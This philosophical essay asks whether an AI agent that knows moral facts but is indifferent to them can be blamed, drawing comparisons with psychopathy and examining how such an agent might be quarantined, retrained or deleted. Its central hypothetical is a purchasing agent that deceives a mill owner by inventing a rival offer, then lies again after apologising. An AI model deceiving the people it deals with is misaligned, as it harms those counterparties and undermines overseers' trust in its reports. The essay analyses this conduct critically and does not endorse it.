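Much of what we call moral knowledge consists of facts like these. The agent could explain that the lie stopped the mill owner from deciding for herself what she could afford. If it knew this when it wrote to her, its lie showed indifference to her freedom to decide, as well as to the truth. Arpaly and Schroeder think an agent is blameworthy to the extent that its act shows such a lack of concern, so this knowledge could make the agent more blameworthy. But it would be more blameworthy because it knew what the lie would do to her, not because it also knew that people call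 such a lie wrong.

Arpaly and Schroeder's account gives us little reason to blame an indifferent AI more than an AI that knows the same facts but has never heard of morality. One might object that an agent that knowingly does wrong also shows that it does not want to do what is right. But Arpaly and Schroeder count a desire as good only if it is a desire for the right, correctly conceived. If utilitarianism is true, a good desire is a desire for people to be happy, which is different from a desire to do whatever is right.

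### The limits of the conclusion

Altehenger and colleagues claim only that AI systems can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. To blame Tesber in this sense is to think badly of it, for example by judging it ruthless, and to disapprove of what it did. Such blame does not involve resentment or indignation, or imply that Tesber deserves punishment or owes anyone a justification. Tesber's designers and users may be to blame as well.

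Disapproving of an AI could still be useful. Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* that blaming AI systems can serve many of the same functions as blaming people, which gives us some reason to do it. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte give examples, such as making it clear that we do not accept what happened. But they recognise that we could have good reasons to protest against something that was not blameworthy, so the usefulness of blame cannot show that it is fitting.

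The conclusion also offers little help to people who want someone to punish. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, describe the worry that a learning system may do harm that its makers and users could neither foresee nor control, so that nobody is responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. If Tesber is blameworthy only in the attributability sense, the dead man's family can call it ruthless, but there may still be nobody who deserves punishment for his death.

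Talbert and Angela Smith, though, hold that an agent is accountable for any wrong we can attribute to it. Altehenger and colleagues admit that this view seems to have implausible implications when combined with the desire-based account, and they reject the view partly for that reason. Someone who agrees with Talbert therefore cannot accept their argument as a modest claim about disapproval, because if it is sound, the man's family could justifiably resent the taxi as well as disapprove of it.

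## Holding an agent to account when it feels no empathy

Besides thinking badly of the purchasing agent, the mill owner may want it to appreciate what its lie did to her and apologise sincerely. David Shoemaker thinks anger at a slight always includes a demand of this kind, so it is fitting only toward agents capable of empathy. But he thinks an agent without empathy can still be responsible in other ways.

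### Character, judgment and regard

Shoemaker's book *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015) starts from the mixed feelings many of us have about people with conditions such as psychopathy, autism or dementia. We might think that a woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease can no longer make sensible decisions, and still call her kind. In *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins* (2018), he objects that earlier theories treated such people as either fully responsible or, more often, not responsible at all. He distinguishes three senses of responsibility, each with its own object and its own emotions.

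Attributability concerns character, which is what someone cares about emotionally and what she is committed to because she thinks it worthwhile. We admire people for good character and want to be like them, and we disdain people for bad character.

Answerability concerns judgment. The emotions tied to it are pride and regret about our own decisions, and approval and disapproval of other people's. If I ask why you sold your house, I want to know why you sold it instead of keeping it. So you can answer for the sale only if you can see the reasons for keeping the house.

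Accountability concerns regard, which means taking other people seriously. The emotions associated with it are gratitude and anger, including the anger in resentment and indignation. Shoemaker thinks of regard as a way of perceiving people rather than a judgment about them. For example, a husband may sincerely judge that his wife's feelings matter, yet talk about his new car all through dinner without noticing that she has been crying.

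Regard depends on identifying empathy, which means partly taking up another person's perspective as one's own. Meyer (2016), in *Flavors of Responsibility*, quotes Shoemaker's distinction between people who empathise in this way and detached empathisers, who observe another person's mind like spies. Talbert's (2016) review of Shoemaker's book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, explains that someone can take up another person's perspective either by coming to see what matters to her as a possible reason or by coming to feel what she feels. The purchasing agent needed at most detached empathy to guess that the mill owner would match a lower offer.

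Anger makes sense only toward someone capable of identifying empathy. An angry person demands that the offender appreciate what he has done to someone, and there is no point in demanding this of a person who can't.

According to Shoemaker, an agent can have any of the three kinds of responsibility without the others. His verdicts on three groups of people show how they come apart:

| | Can we fittingly disdain them for their character? | Can we fittingly disapprove of their judgments? | Can we fittingly be angry at their lack of regard? |
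| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychopaths | Yes | Yes, except about other people's interests | No, or much less |
| People with high-functioning autism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Many adults with mild intellectual disabilities | Yes | No | Yes |

Shoemaker did not always make the exception for psychopaths. In a 2011 article that Meyer compares with the book, he held that psychopaths were answerable because they acted for reasons they could give. One murderer, for example, told the psychologist Kent Kiehl that his girlfriend had "pushed all my buttons". By 2015, Shoemaker also required an ability to see the reasons against the act. Other people's pain tends not to strike psychopaths as a reason, so on this view they could be answerable for a bad investment but not for an assault.

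Shoemaker also had trouble judging psychopaths' character. They seem to care so little about anything, including their own futures, that they may have hardly any character for their acts to express. He eventually concluded that they are cruel and manipulative all the same. Meyer agrees, because a psychopath remains callous even if his particular aims change.

Talbert points out that this has an odd result. It allows us to disdain a psychopath for his cruelty, but not to disapprove of him for judging that other people's interests give him no reasons. Yet when we call someone cruel, we usually disapprove of him, partly because of how he judges other people's interests.

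The comparison with autism is also open to question. Shoemaker says some autistic people decide well once they have all the facts but struggle to recognise some of them, especially facts about other people. Suppose an autistic colleague jokes about your weight, doesn't notice that it hurt, and is sorry and stops when you tell him. He may well have an excuse for the first joke, but he has done what your anger demanded, so it is hard to see why the anger was misplaced. A psychopath could know from the start that the joke hurt and carry on. The purchasing agent is more like the psychopath, because the mill owner had told it that she barely breaks even.

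The case of intellectual disability shows what Shoemaker thinks the agent is missing. A woman with a mild disability who pushes her sister over may be unable to explain why she did it instead of walking away, and it may be unfair to criticise her judgment. But we can tell her to look at her sister's face, and she may feel terrible. The purchasing agent, by contrast, can explain at length why a buyer should not invent a rival offer, but it may be unable to feel what its lie did to the seller.

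On Shoemaker's theory, the agent is probably not accountable. It might be answerable for the lie if it can see the owner's reliance on its word as a reason not to lie, and not only predict that people will call it one. Its character is harder to assess, because cares are emotional dispositions and an AI may have none. But Shoemaker attributes cruelty to psychopaths whose cares are very thin, so he might also attribute callousness to an AI that has commitments but no cares.

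### Not feeling and not understanding

Shoemaker also discusses psychopaths more directly in *Psychopathy, Responsibility, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2011), where he rejects attempts to use that distinction to settle whether they are responsible. As Finlay reconstructs the paper, Shoemaker argues instead that psychopaths are insensitive to moral reasons because of their emotional deficiency, and therefore aren't responsible. Finlay's abstract describes this as a lack of criminal responsibility, but the body of his reply makes clear that Shoemaker denies moral responsibility. Shoemaker thinks psychopaths may still be criminally responsible, since they can obey the law for other reasons, such as fear of prison.

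Finlay argues that the first two steps are ambiguous. An emotional deficiency could mean that psychopaths do not feel what others feel, or that they do not understand those feelings either. Insensitivity to moral reasons could mean that psychopaths are not moved by the reasons, or that they do not notice them. Someone can fail to notice a reason in two ways. A man might not realise that a woman objects to what he is doing, or he might know that she objects but not realise that this is a reason to stop.

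Shoemaker says that psychopaths understand other people's emotions and lack only the feeling of empathy. Finlay replies that this lack does not explain why they would fail to notice reasons that depend on those emotions, since anyone who understands the emotions should be able to notice the reasons. It does explain why the reasons would not move them, but that may not be enough to excuse anyone, and it does not fit the evidence that psychopaths often cannot say why an act is wrong. Finlay therefore concludes that psychopaths have a deficit in understanding.

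That evidence comes mainly from Blair's experiment, which later studies have only partly confirmed, so Shoemaker may have been right that psychopaths' main deficit is in feeling. If so, Finlay's other objection would matter more.

The indifferent AI makes this objection easier to assess, because it has the first failing in each pair without clearly having the second:

- It is not moved by moral reasons. This is true by definition.
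- It can notice moral reasons, at least in the sense of knowing which facts people count as reasons and why. In the linen case it also knew the relevant facts.
- It probably does not feel what others feel. The definition does not say so, but we have no good evidence that current AI systems feel anything.
- It understands others' emotions well enough to describe and predict them. Whether this is full understanding depends on whether one can understand a feeling without ever having had one.

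Like Levy, Finlay distinguishes giving one's own verdict from tracking other people's. He says that someone who understood normal people's emotions and deferred to their judgments would give answers almost indistinguishable from theirs. He meant this as an objection, since he thought psychopaths' answers differed from normal people's. But his description is a fair one of an AI that knows what humans would say and why, without accepting any of it.

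The AI therefore fits Shoemaker's picture better than Finlay thought psychopaths did, and we can no longer object that its moral answers are too poor. We can still question whether being unmoved by reasons means not being responsible. As Finlay says, it seems too easy to escape blame just by being unmoved by reasons you are aware of.

Shoemaker could answer that he means an incapacity. He follows Stephen Darwall, who ties moral responsibility to the ability to accept and act on reasons that come from other people's claims on us. But an agent may have that ability and never use it, like the landlord who had not lowered a rent in thirty years. To excuse the AI, we would have to show that nothing could make it act on such a reason, and the definition of an indifferent AI doesn't settle whether that is true.

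Finlay's own view is roughly the opposite of Shoemaker's. He suggests that an agent may be morally responsible for a wrong if it acted intentionally, knew the facts that made the act wrong and had no false belief that would excuse it. Its indifference to those facts is then a fault in its character. Psychopaths would meet these conditions whenever they knew the facts, and so would the purchasing agent, provided it really has intentions and knowledge. But Finlay uses "moral responsibility" to mean only that we can fittingly judge that the agent did wrong from bad character, which is closer to attributability than to accountability.

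### Claims that run both ways

Watson holds that accountability requires a capacity for moral reciprocity. On his view, we hold one another to demands as members of a group in which everyone can make and recognise them. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) quotes his remark that accountable beings are "answerable to others for how we lead our lives", and takes this to mean that they can recognise other people's interests and claims.

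The purchasing agent can identify the mill owner's claim to the truth, since it explained it to the auditor. But recognising the claim in Watson's sense presumably also requires treating it as binding, which an indifferent AI does not do. If the AI is incapable of treating the claim as binding, Watson would not hold it accountable.

The agent may also be unable to make moral claims of its own. If the mill sent thinner sheets than it had promised, the agent would complain, and might write that the hotel chain had relied on the mill's word, but the claim would be the chain's. A human buyer also complains on her employer's behalf, but she would have a complaint of her own if the mill owner lied to her about, say, whether the mill had a job open. It is unclear whether the owner could owe the agent itself anything. If not, the two could exchange complaints without standing in the kind of relation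 Watson has in mind.

### One kind of responsibility or three

Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, replies to Shoemaker's earlier article and rejects the division, arguing that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgments about reasons, because it makes sense to ask them to justify it. They need not have thought about those reasons at the time or remember them now.

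Smith argues that attributability is not a separate kind of responsibility, because we withdraw judgments of character once we learn that someone is not answerable. Suppose we call Joe a coward for not visiting his injured friend in hospital, then learn that he has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. We would take back the word "coward", even though the disorder explains much of his behavior.

Smith argues against treating accountability as a separate kind of responsibility, using Shoemaker's own example of a married couple. George gives Martha carnations every anniversary, though she has hinted for years that she dislikes them, and she is quietly disappointed. In another version, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks George is only answerable for the carnations but accountable for the affairs. Smith replies that the affairs differ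 only in being much worse. If Martha finally lost her temper about the carnations, nothing about George would have changed, so his kind of responsibility can't have changed either.

Smith's reply about George is convincing, because Shoemaker's example changes how serious the wrong is but not what the wrongdoer is able to do. The reply is less effective against the theory in Shoemaker's later book, which separates the kinds of responsibility by people's abilities. The woman who cannot justify pushing her sister but feels terrible about it seems accountable without being answerable in any demanding sense. Smith could say that the push still reflected a simple kind of judgment.

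Others doubt the later theory too. Talbert argues in *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility* that Shoemaker gives too little support for the abilities he requires, so we may not be able to separate the kinds of responsibility as he hopes. In *Shoemaker on sentiments and quality of will*, Bennett (2019) finds it unclear what Shoemaker's argument for the three kinds is. If it rests on claims about how human emotions are built, Bennett thinks Shoemaker has not established them.

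If Smith is right, whether we can hold the agent to account depends on whether its lie reflected a judgment about reasons, and its lack of empathy does not matter by itself. We could ask the agent why it lied, and it would certainly answer, but the answer could be a flattering story made up afterwards. Smith discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that people often justify their moral reactions with such stories, but she thinks the reactions may still embody judgments. That is a reasonable assumption about a human being, but we would have to find out whether it is true of a language model. It would help to ask the same running copy that told the lie and to compare its answer with its chain of thought.

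### Whether an agent has to feel anything

Véliz argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they are not sentient, meaning they feel no pleasure or pain. She compares them to philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly like us but have no experiences. A moral zombie might give to charity or betray a friend without feeling anything about either.

Véliz's argument has two parts. First, you can't understand what it means to hurt someone unless you know from experience what pain is like. You need not have had the same pain, but you must have felt something. Second, following Hume, she holds that beliefs alone don't motivate anyone to act morally, and that a being without feelings cannot value anything. At most it has a list of "values" with a number beside each. If a robot stops standing on your foot when you say that it hurts, it is following an instruction, not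 responding to the reason you gave.

Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it reasons, and that an algorithm cannot decline its task on ethical grounds. These supporting claims now look dated, because language models do change their answers when users argue with them, and at least one agent stayed out of the attack on Hugging Face after calling it malicious. But her main argument does not depend on behaviour, since a moral zombie behaves just as well as we do. She admits that she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, and puts the burden of proof on those who think otherwise.

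Véliz also cites psychopaths, who are often intelligent but lack remorse and sympathy, as evidence that intelligence does not bring moral agency. But psychopaths are sentient, so they are a poor example for a claim about sentience. Novelli, in *Psychopathic Killer Robots!*, reports that they react much less than other people to the threat of an electric shock but still dislike shocks, so they know what pain is like. If they cannot appreciate morality, they must lack something else, and an AI that acquired feelings might lack it too.

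Sentience might still be necessary, but that depends on what we want it for, and the case is weakest for the epistemic condition. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain. If one of them broke a guest's finger for a bet, we would not accept that he didn't know what he was doing. Véliz could say that he understands pain by drawing on fear or grief he has felt, and we have no example of a person who has never felt anything to test her claim on. But she argues mainly from pain, and the agent's explanation of what was wrong with the lie did not mention pain or any other experience. Perhaps the agent could not fully grasp why losing the mill would be terrible for the person it lied to, but it could still know enough to be blameworthy for the deception.

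Whether regard requires sentience depends on how an agent comes to have it. Feeling what the mill owner feels requires sentience by definition, but coming to see what matters to her as a reason does not obviously require it. Shoemaker might disagree, since Véliz quotes him as saying that without feeling, our options would be "flat and without salience". But the purchasing agent's options do not seem flat, since it pursues a lower price through one email after another and drops whatever does not help. If a low price can matter to an unfeeling system, it is hard to see why a supplier's livelihood never could. Véliz would reply that nothing really matters to such a system. That is consistent, but it would also mean that the agent never wanted the lower price, and so never really lied to get it.

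Sentience matters most when we ask what a resentful person demands of the wrongdoer. If being angry means demanding that the agent *feel* what it did to the mill owner, an unfeeling agent cannot comply, and on Shoemaker's view her anger is unfitting. Talbert doubts that anger has to involve this demand, much as he doubts that resentment implies that the wrongdoer could have recognised the moral reasons. He points out that we blame the dead, who will never acknowledge anything, and the committed torturer or Mafioso, whom we have little hope of getting through to. Shoemaker can reply that a Mafioso has a dormant capacity for empathy. The dead have no such capacity, but they could have recognised the wrong when they did it, and an AI that has never felt anything might never have been able to. So these examples weaken the link between anger and acknowledgment, but they don't show that anger can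 be fitting towards something that was never able to feel. Talbert also has in mind anger at unjustifiable cruelty, which the purchasing agent may not have shown.

### Asking the agent to apologise

We can also start from what people do when they hold someone responsible, and work back to what the agent must be like. *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard, 2021) uses current accounts of responsibility, including Shoemaker's, to outline how we might hold machines responsible. In a follow-up article, Tigard contrasts the view that responsibility consists of facts about an agent with the view that it depends on how people react to the agent in a particular context. The second view leaves more room for AI, because people can direct demands and sanctions at a system without first settling whether it has feelings.

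In his notes, Tigard concedes that the result differs from the robust responsibility we ascribe to people, and that sanctions are less likely to work on an AI more intelligent than we are. If the mill owner complained and the developers used her complaint to train the agent to be honest, she would have held it responsible in something like his sense. The practice could be well worth having, but that would not show that the agent is blameworthy.

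Suppose the mill owner writes to the agent and demands an apology. Within seconds, the agent replies that there was no other offer, that she had a right to decide on true information, and that it is deeply sorry. The next morning, it emails a towel supplier and invents a rival offer.

She has gained a written admission that she can take to the hotel chain. But the apology was supposed to show that the agent had taken in what it did, and she has little reason to think it had. Novelli repeats Robert Hare's account of a young prisoner who said that of course he felt remorse for a murder, then explained that he didn't "feel bad inside about it". Another prisoner spoke tenderly of his hard-working mother, but he had stolen from her and planned to spend what was left of her money on a party.

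Novelli thought that competent use of moral language would be some evidence that a machine had feelings, because psychopaths' lack of feeling seems to impair their use of it. The chatbot he quotes was nowhere near competent. When asked what was immoral, it answered that it was the fact of having a child. Today's models easily use moral language well, but this is weak evidence of feeling, because they learned to write apologies from an enormous number of sincere ones. Fluency might be evidence of feeling in a person who would struggle to fake remorse, but it is much weaker evidence in a system trained to write whatever the occasion calls for.

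The lie to the towel supplier is better evidence, but if it came from a fresh copy that had never heard of the mill owner, it does not show that yesterday's apology was insincere. An auditor could instead have the copy that apologised negotiate with the towel supplier straight away. If that copy lied again, it clearly had not taken the owner's complaint as a reason not to lie, but if it told the truth, it might only be keeping its story consistent. It would be more convincing if the copy also corrected, without a prompt, an earlier lie that no supplier had discovered.

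Feeling would not settle the matter either. Most suppliers would rather deal with a human buyer who said a flat "sorry", refunded the money and never invented an offer again than with one who wept as he apologised and lied again within the month, even if they suspected that the first felt very little. If the mill owner wants the agent to recognise her claim and act on it, an AI without feelings could perhaps satisfy her, though one indifferent to her claim would not. If she wants it to feel sorry, it may be unable to. The hotel chain can at least return her 8 per cent and promise to check the agent's messages. It will still exist next month to keep that promise, whereas the copy of the agent that apologised will not.

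## Punishment, restraint and treatment of agents that know but do not care

Suppose a court tries the linen salesman for fraud. His psychopathy would probably not excuse him, and it might lengthen his sentence. Courts do not try software, but somebody would still have to decide whether to stop, retrain or delete the purchasing agent.

### Why psychopathy rarely excuses a crime

English judges set out the best-known test of insanity, the M'Naghten rules, in 1843. The rules excuse a defendant who, because of a disease of the mind, did not know what he was doing or did not know that it was wrong. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code sec. 4.01*, a model for US legislators, is broader. It excuses a defendant who, because of a mental disease or defect, "lacks substantial capacity" either to appreciate that his conduct is criminal or wrongful, or to obey the law. According to the Department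 of Justice's *Insanity—Prior Law*, most US federal courts used some form of this test until a new statute replaced it in 1984.

The salesman would be unlikely to succeed with an insanity defense under the M'Naghten rules. He knew that the other customer did not exist, and he knew that his act was wrong if "wrong" means illegal. If it means morally wrong, his lawyer could borrow Neil Levy's argument that psychopaths only track what other people call wrong. The lawyer would have a stronger argument under the Model Penal Code, since a person might know that an act is wrong without appreciating it. But the code excludes abnormalities that appear only in repeated crime or antisocial conduct. This need not rule out psychopathy, because callousness is not conduct, though much of the evidence for the diagnosis usually comes from past misconduct.

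Jefferson and Sifferd (2018), in *Are Psychopaths Legally Insane?*, argue that a diagnosis of psychopathy would not by itself establish insanity, even if every court accepted psychopathy as a mental illness. The defendant would also have to show that the illness had impaired his understanding or, under the Model Penal Code, his control. People with the diagnosis differ too much for a court to assume this. Researchers describe "primary" psychopaths, who feel little anxiety or fear, and "secondary" ones, who are anxious, impulsive and easily frustrated. So Jefferson and Sifferd think a diagnosis is at best a reason for further tests. A defendant with a serious deficit might also claim diminished capacity, meaning that he could not form the intention the crime requires, but this would hardly help a salesman who had planned his lie.

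Psychopathy matters more at sentencing, where courts often treat it as a reason for a harsher sentence. Godman and Jefferson cite a review in which offenders with high scores on Hare's checklist were three times as likely as others to reoffend, and four times as likely to reoffend violently. Prosecutors have used psychopathy to argue for the death penalty over a life sentence. Prison both punishes offenders and protects the public, so psychopathy can lengthen a sentence by making the offender look dangerous, even though it may reduce the punishment he deserves.

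### Morse's case for excusing severe psychopaths

In *Psychopathy and Criminal Responsibility* (2008), Stephen Morse argues that psychopaths lack moral rationality, and that the law should change so that courts excuse severe psychopaths for crimes that violate other people's moral rights. Godman and Jefferson quote his remark that it is "as if they are morally colour blind", so that only fear of punishment gives them a reason not to hurt anyone. Presumably a severe psychopath could still be guilty of an offence that violates nobody's rights, such as fishing without a licence. It would be hard to explain to someone he assaulted why he was responsible for the fishing but not for the assault.

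Morse does not want to release dangerous people, so he considers civil commitment, in which a court confines someone because of a disorder and the danger he poses, and periodically reviews the decision, but he also sees difficulties with it. Suppose that 10 in every 100 offenders with low psychopathy scores would commit another violent crime, and that high scorers are four times as likely to. Detaining 100 high scorers would stop the 40 who would commit another violent crime, but it would also lock up 60 who would not. The reviews might not help those 60 much, because no treatment is fully effective and officials would be reluctant to release them. Morse therefore expects that psychopaths would avoid pleading insanity and prefer prison, where they at least have a chance of parole.

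The legal scholar Ken Levy (2011), not to be confused with the philosopher Neil Levy, denies that psychopaths are insane but thinks the state should still detain the dangerous ones. Since the state may commit people who are both dangerous and mentally ill, he argues that psychopathy should count as a mental illness. Morse objects to committing people after a prison sentence, as some places do with sexual offenders, because the state would first punish them as responsible for their conduct and then confine them as if they were not.

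### Blame and punishment without full desert

Godman and Jefferson would keep most psychopaths in the ordinary criminal courts. They are unsure how much blame psychopaths deserve, but they think blame and punishment have good effects and show which behaviour a society will not accept. In some programmes, parents learned to show approval and disapproval consistently, and their children's psychopathic traits or behaviour improved somewhat. Treating such children as beyond help might make them worse.

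These reasons could also justify punishing an innocent man whom everyone believed to be guilty, so some desert still seems necessary. Godman and Jefferson suggest that a minimal kind may be enough, which requires only that the offender understand the norm and have some grasp of the reasons for it. But minimal desert seems to justify only modest punishment. If the salesman only half grasps why his lie was wrong, we might convict him of fraud, but it is hard to see why he should serve as long as a swindler who grasps it fully, let alone longer.

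The purchasing agent can explain both the norm and its rationale, so it seems to meet the minimal requirement at least as well as the salesman. Blame is less likely to have the same good effects on an AI. It can help a child partly by showing him that other people think he can change, whereas a developer can change an AI without blaming it. Godman and Jefferson also recommend erring on the side of accountability when we do not know how severe someone's psychopathy is. That is sensible advice about people because most of them are morally competent, but we have no similar reason to presume that an AI is.

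In *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility*, Ramirez thinks we can hold psychopaths to account even though they are not morally responsible. He accepts that it is unfair to resent people who cannot understand moral reasons, but agrees with Talbert that a psychopath who robs you has judged that nothing about you counts against doing so. Ramirez thinks contempt, hatred and disgust are fitting responses to this judgment because they do not presuppose that the robber understands morality.

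Ramirez compares the psychopath to an atheist who works on her town's holy day. Her neighbours should not condemn her in religious terms, but he thinks their contempt may be appropriate, since she has judged that nothing counts against working. Many people would find their contempt unfair too, because she has hurt nobody. The psychopath has hurt somebody, but if he deserves contempt for that, the comparison with the atheist does not support Ramirez's argument. Hatred is also not obviously milder than resentment, since a person who resents you may still want an apology, while one who hates you may only want you gone. If it is unfair to resent the psychopath, we need to know why it is fair to hate him.

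### What psychopaths and AI agents have in common

Newspapers have compared AI systems to psychopaths for years. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, asks what the comparison could teach us about responsibility. She compares AI agents designed to find the best way to achieve a goal with "subclinical" psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative but not especially impulsive or violent. Both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, but they can work out how to achieve their goals and can recognise and imitate human emotions.

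Psychopaths are conscious but lack moral emotions because their emotions are abnormal. Nerantzi thinks AI agents also lack moral emotions, but her reason is that there is not enough evidence that they feel anything at all. She sorts the arguments about both into denial theses, which hold that the agent is not responsible, and acceptance theses, which hold that it is or could be.

| | Psychopaths | AI agents |
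| --- | --- | --- |
| Denial | Without moral emotions, they cannot respond to moral reasons, so it is unfair to blame or convict them | They lack feelings, consciousness and other things that moral agents need, and cannot suffer punishment |
| Acceptance | They can reason about what to do and they know the rules, which is enough | Criminal law could hold them responsible without treating them as full moral agents, as it does with corporations |

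The law mostly holds psychopaths responsible, while most writers deny that AI agents can be. Nerantzi thinks each debate can inform the other. If we excuse AI agents because they have no moral emotions, we should reconsider whether to convict psychopaths. If we still convict psychopaths, a lack of moral emotions is not a good enough reason to rule out criminal responsibility for AI.

### Whether we have to treat them alike

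Nerantzi's demand for consistency is reasonable, but people can meet it without changing their minds about psychopaths. If a library refuses a card to a child from another town, it doesn't follow that it should refuse an adult from that town, because the child's age might have been reason enough. Similarly, someone can excuse AI because it has no feelings of any kind and still blame psychopaths, who have many.

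That person should explain why feelings matter to blame. If they matter only because guilt and compassion depend on them, a psychopath who has other feelings but not these is in the same position as the AI, and Nerantzi's argument succeeds. If they matter because only a being with feelings can suffer punishment, the psychopath and the AI do differ, but that difference concerns punishment and does not show that the AI is blameless.

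It is also unclear how many psychopaths lack moral emotions completely. Psychopathic traits come in degrees, and Nerantzi relies partly on Blair's disputed findings. She also cites a study in which psychopaths tolerated more pain than other people, and suggests that this may strengthen the case for excusing them. But someone can tolerate pain and still feel it, and a prisoner who hopes for parole clearly minds losing his freedom.

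Nerantzi makes the more limited claim that our treatment of psychopaths removes one obstacle to holding AI responsible, though an AI might still lack consciousness, autonomy or something else that responsibility requires. This seems right. If a colour-blind man can pass a driving test, colour-blindness alone should not disqualify anyone from driving, but another colour-blind person might still be unable to drive.

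### Criminal responsibility for AI

Nerantzi describes two arguments that criminal law could apply to AI even if we haven't settled whether AI is morally responsible. Lagioia and Sartor (2020) argue that some AI systems respond to reasons well enough for criminal responsibility, because they can choose effective means to their goals, which is all the law requires of subclinical psychopaths. Abbott and Sarch (2019) define culpability as insufficient regard for interests the law protects, and think an AI might show the functional equivalent of this. The purchasing agent seems to fit both descriptions, since it worked out how to lower the price and gave the mill owner's interests no weight in doing so. But both pairs of scholars doubt we would gain anything by punishing an AI.

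The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that future military robots could be blameworthy even if they felt no pain, and that whether to punish them depends on why we punish people. It describes hypothetical robots with "machine guilt", a state that records a wrong act after human criticism and makes the robot change how it makes decisions. An indifferent AI could recognize that it had done wrong, but this would not by itself change what it did next.

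Punishment meant to make a wrongdoer suffer is pointless for an AI without feelings. Punishment meant to deter might work on an AI that avoids fines, like the one in the hypothetical experiment with 100 scenarios. Nerantzi similarly suggests looking at economic motives for avoiding punishment. But the hotel chain would pay the fine, so the threat would influence the agent only if somebody had built it to protect the chain's money. Punishment meant to reform would amount to engineers retraining the agent, which they would do whether or not it was to blame.

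Ordinary people seem willing to blame AI anyway. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart asked 347 Americans about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a company. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser despite being aware of a 20 per cent risk of polluting the groundwater. One group read about a simple robot with no concept of pollution or human health. A second group read about a robot that had these concepts and could form hypotheses about what people think. A third read about a robot that had also learned something like human emotions, such as associating distress with a low battery.

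Participants thought the simple robot much less reckless than the other two and blamed it less. Of those two, they blamed the robot with something like emotions no more than the one without, which suggests that people do not require emotions for blame. But distress linked to a low battery is very different from compassion, so the study does not show whether real moral emotions would matter. Kneer and Stuart conclude that people will blame an AI only if it has some understanding of minds, but the robots they compared also differed in whether they had the concepts of pollution and health, which might explain the result.

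Participants thought the company less reckless, and its decision to use the robot less wrong, when the robot was more sophisticated. The difference in blame fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.055). Kneer and Stuart take this as a sign that people move blame from companies to machines. Participants may instead have thought, reasonably, that it is worse to let a robot spread fertiliser if the robot does not know what pollution is. Still, a hotel chain that publicly blamed its purchasing agent might escape some of the blame it deserved.

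### The quarantine model

We can also ask how to protect people from an agent without asking what the agent deserves. The philosopher Derk Pereboom defends this approach in *Living without Free Will* (2001). He doubts that anyone has the kind of free will that would make them deserve punishment, so he justifies confining dangerous criminals by analogy with quarantine.

A woman who catches a deadly infection on a train has done nothing wrong, but the authorities may isolate her to protect other people. They must not make her isolation harsher than safety requires, so if staying at home is enough, they must not lock her in a hospital. They should also try to cure her and release her once she is no longer infectious. Pereboom argues that we may restrain dangerous offenders on the same grounds and within the same limits, even if they are not to blame for what they did. Cordelia Fine and Jeanette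 Kennett similarly appeal to society's right of self-defence to justify detaining dangerous psychopaths.

The quarantine model might allow the state to detain a psychopath before he commits a crime, because quarantine can apply to people who have not yet infected anyone. It could also keep a petty thief locked up for decades if he remained dangerous, whereas a sentence based on desert would end. The 60 harmless people in the civil commitment example would have the same complaint under this model. The limit on harshness helps them a little, because they should be held in comfortable conditions while others assess whether they are safe.

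### An indifferent AI without interests

If the purchasing agent has no interests, nothing that happens to it can be bad for it. The limits on quarantine protect the person in quarantine, so they would not apply to the agent. The hotel chain could pause, retrain or delete it, and would need to consider only the effects on everyone else.

Those effects could still favour a mild measure. Deleting the agent might destroy evidence that the auditor needs to find other suppliers it deceived. Retraining might teach the agent to hide its lies better, so putting it back to work without testing it on new cases would be risky. The simplest precaution might be to have a member of staff read its messages before it sends them.

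The worry about false positives would largely disappear. If the chain paused 100 agents and only 40 of them would have lied to anyone, it would lose some convenience but would not wrong the other 60. The chain could therefore act on much weaker evidence than a court should need to confine a person.

### An indifferent AI that may have interests

We may never be sure that the agent has no interests. It might have feelings that nobody can detect, and on some theories of well-being, having desires is enough for things to go well or badly for it. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argue in *Is There a Tension between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025) that there is a moderately strong conflict between protecting people from AI systems and protecting the systems themselves. Many safety measures constrain, deceive, monitor or alter the system, which would raise serious ethical questions if we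 did it to people or animals. For instance, tests like the blackmail experiments deceive the model, and auditors monitor its thinking by reading its chain of thought. Long, Sebo and Sims recommend looking for measures that serve both safety and welfare, and preparing for the conflicts that remain.

A simple calculation shows how uncertainty about interests could affect the choice. Let *p* be the probability that the agent will do serious harm if nobody intervenes, and *H* the size of that harm. Suppose a measure would completely prevent the harm, at a cost *C* to other people. Let *q* be the probability that the agent has interests, and *W* how much the measure would set them back if it does. The measure is worth taking if

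*pH* > *C* + *qW*.

Suppose *p* is 0.1 and *H* is 100, so the expected harm is 10. Suppose also that pausing or deleting the agent would place a burden of 3 on other people. If *q* is 0.2, and *W* is 5 for a pause and 60 for deletion, the total burden is 4 for the pause and 15 for deletion, so the pause is worth it but deletion is not. If the agent certainly had no interests, the total would be 3 for either one, and both would be worth it. Nobody knows the real values of *q* and *W*, and Pereboom's model is stricter than this calculation. Under Pereboom's model, even if deletion passed this test, it would be impermissible whenever a pause protected people just as well.

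Pausing an AI may be much easier on it than quarantine is on a person. A woman quarantined for a month gets bored, misses her children and never gets that month back, while an AI that is not running does not wait or grow older. But a permanent pause could deprive the AI of as much as deletion would, so its developers should keep looking for a way to make it safe.

Retraining resembles a cure, which the quarantine model favours. But we usually need a stronger reason to alter someone's mind against her will than to confine her. Retraining might also fail to benefit the agent. If the agent is the network, it survives with better dispositions, but if it is the character that lied to the mill owner, enough retraining might replace it with a different character.

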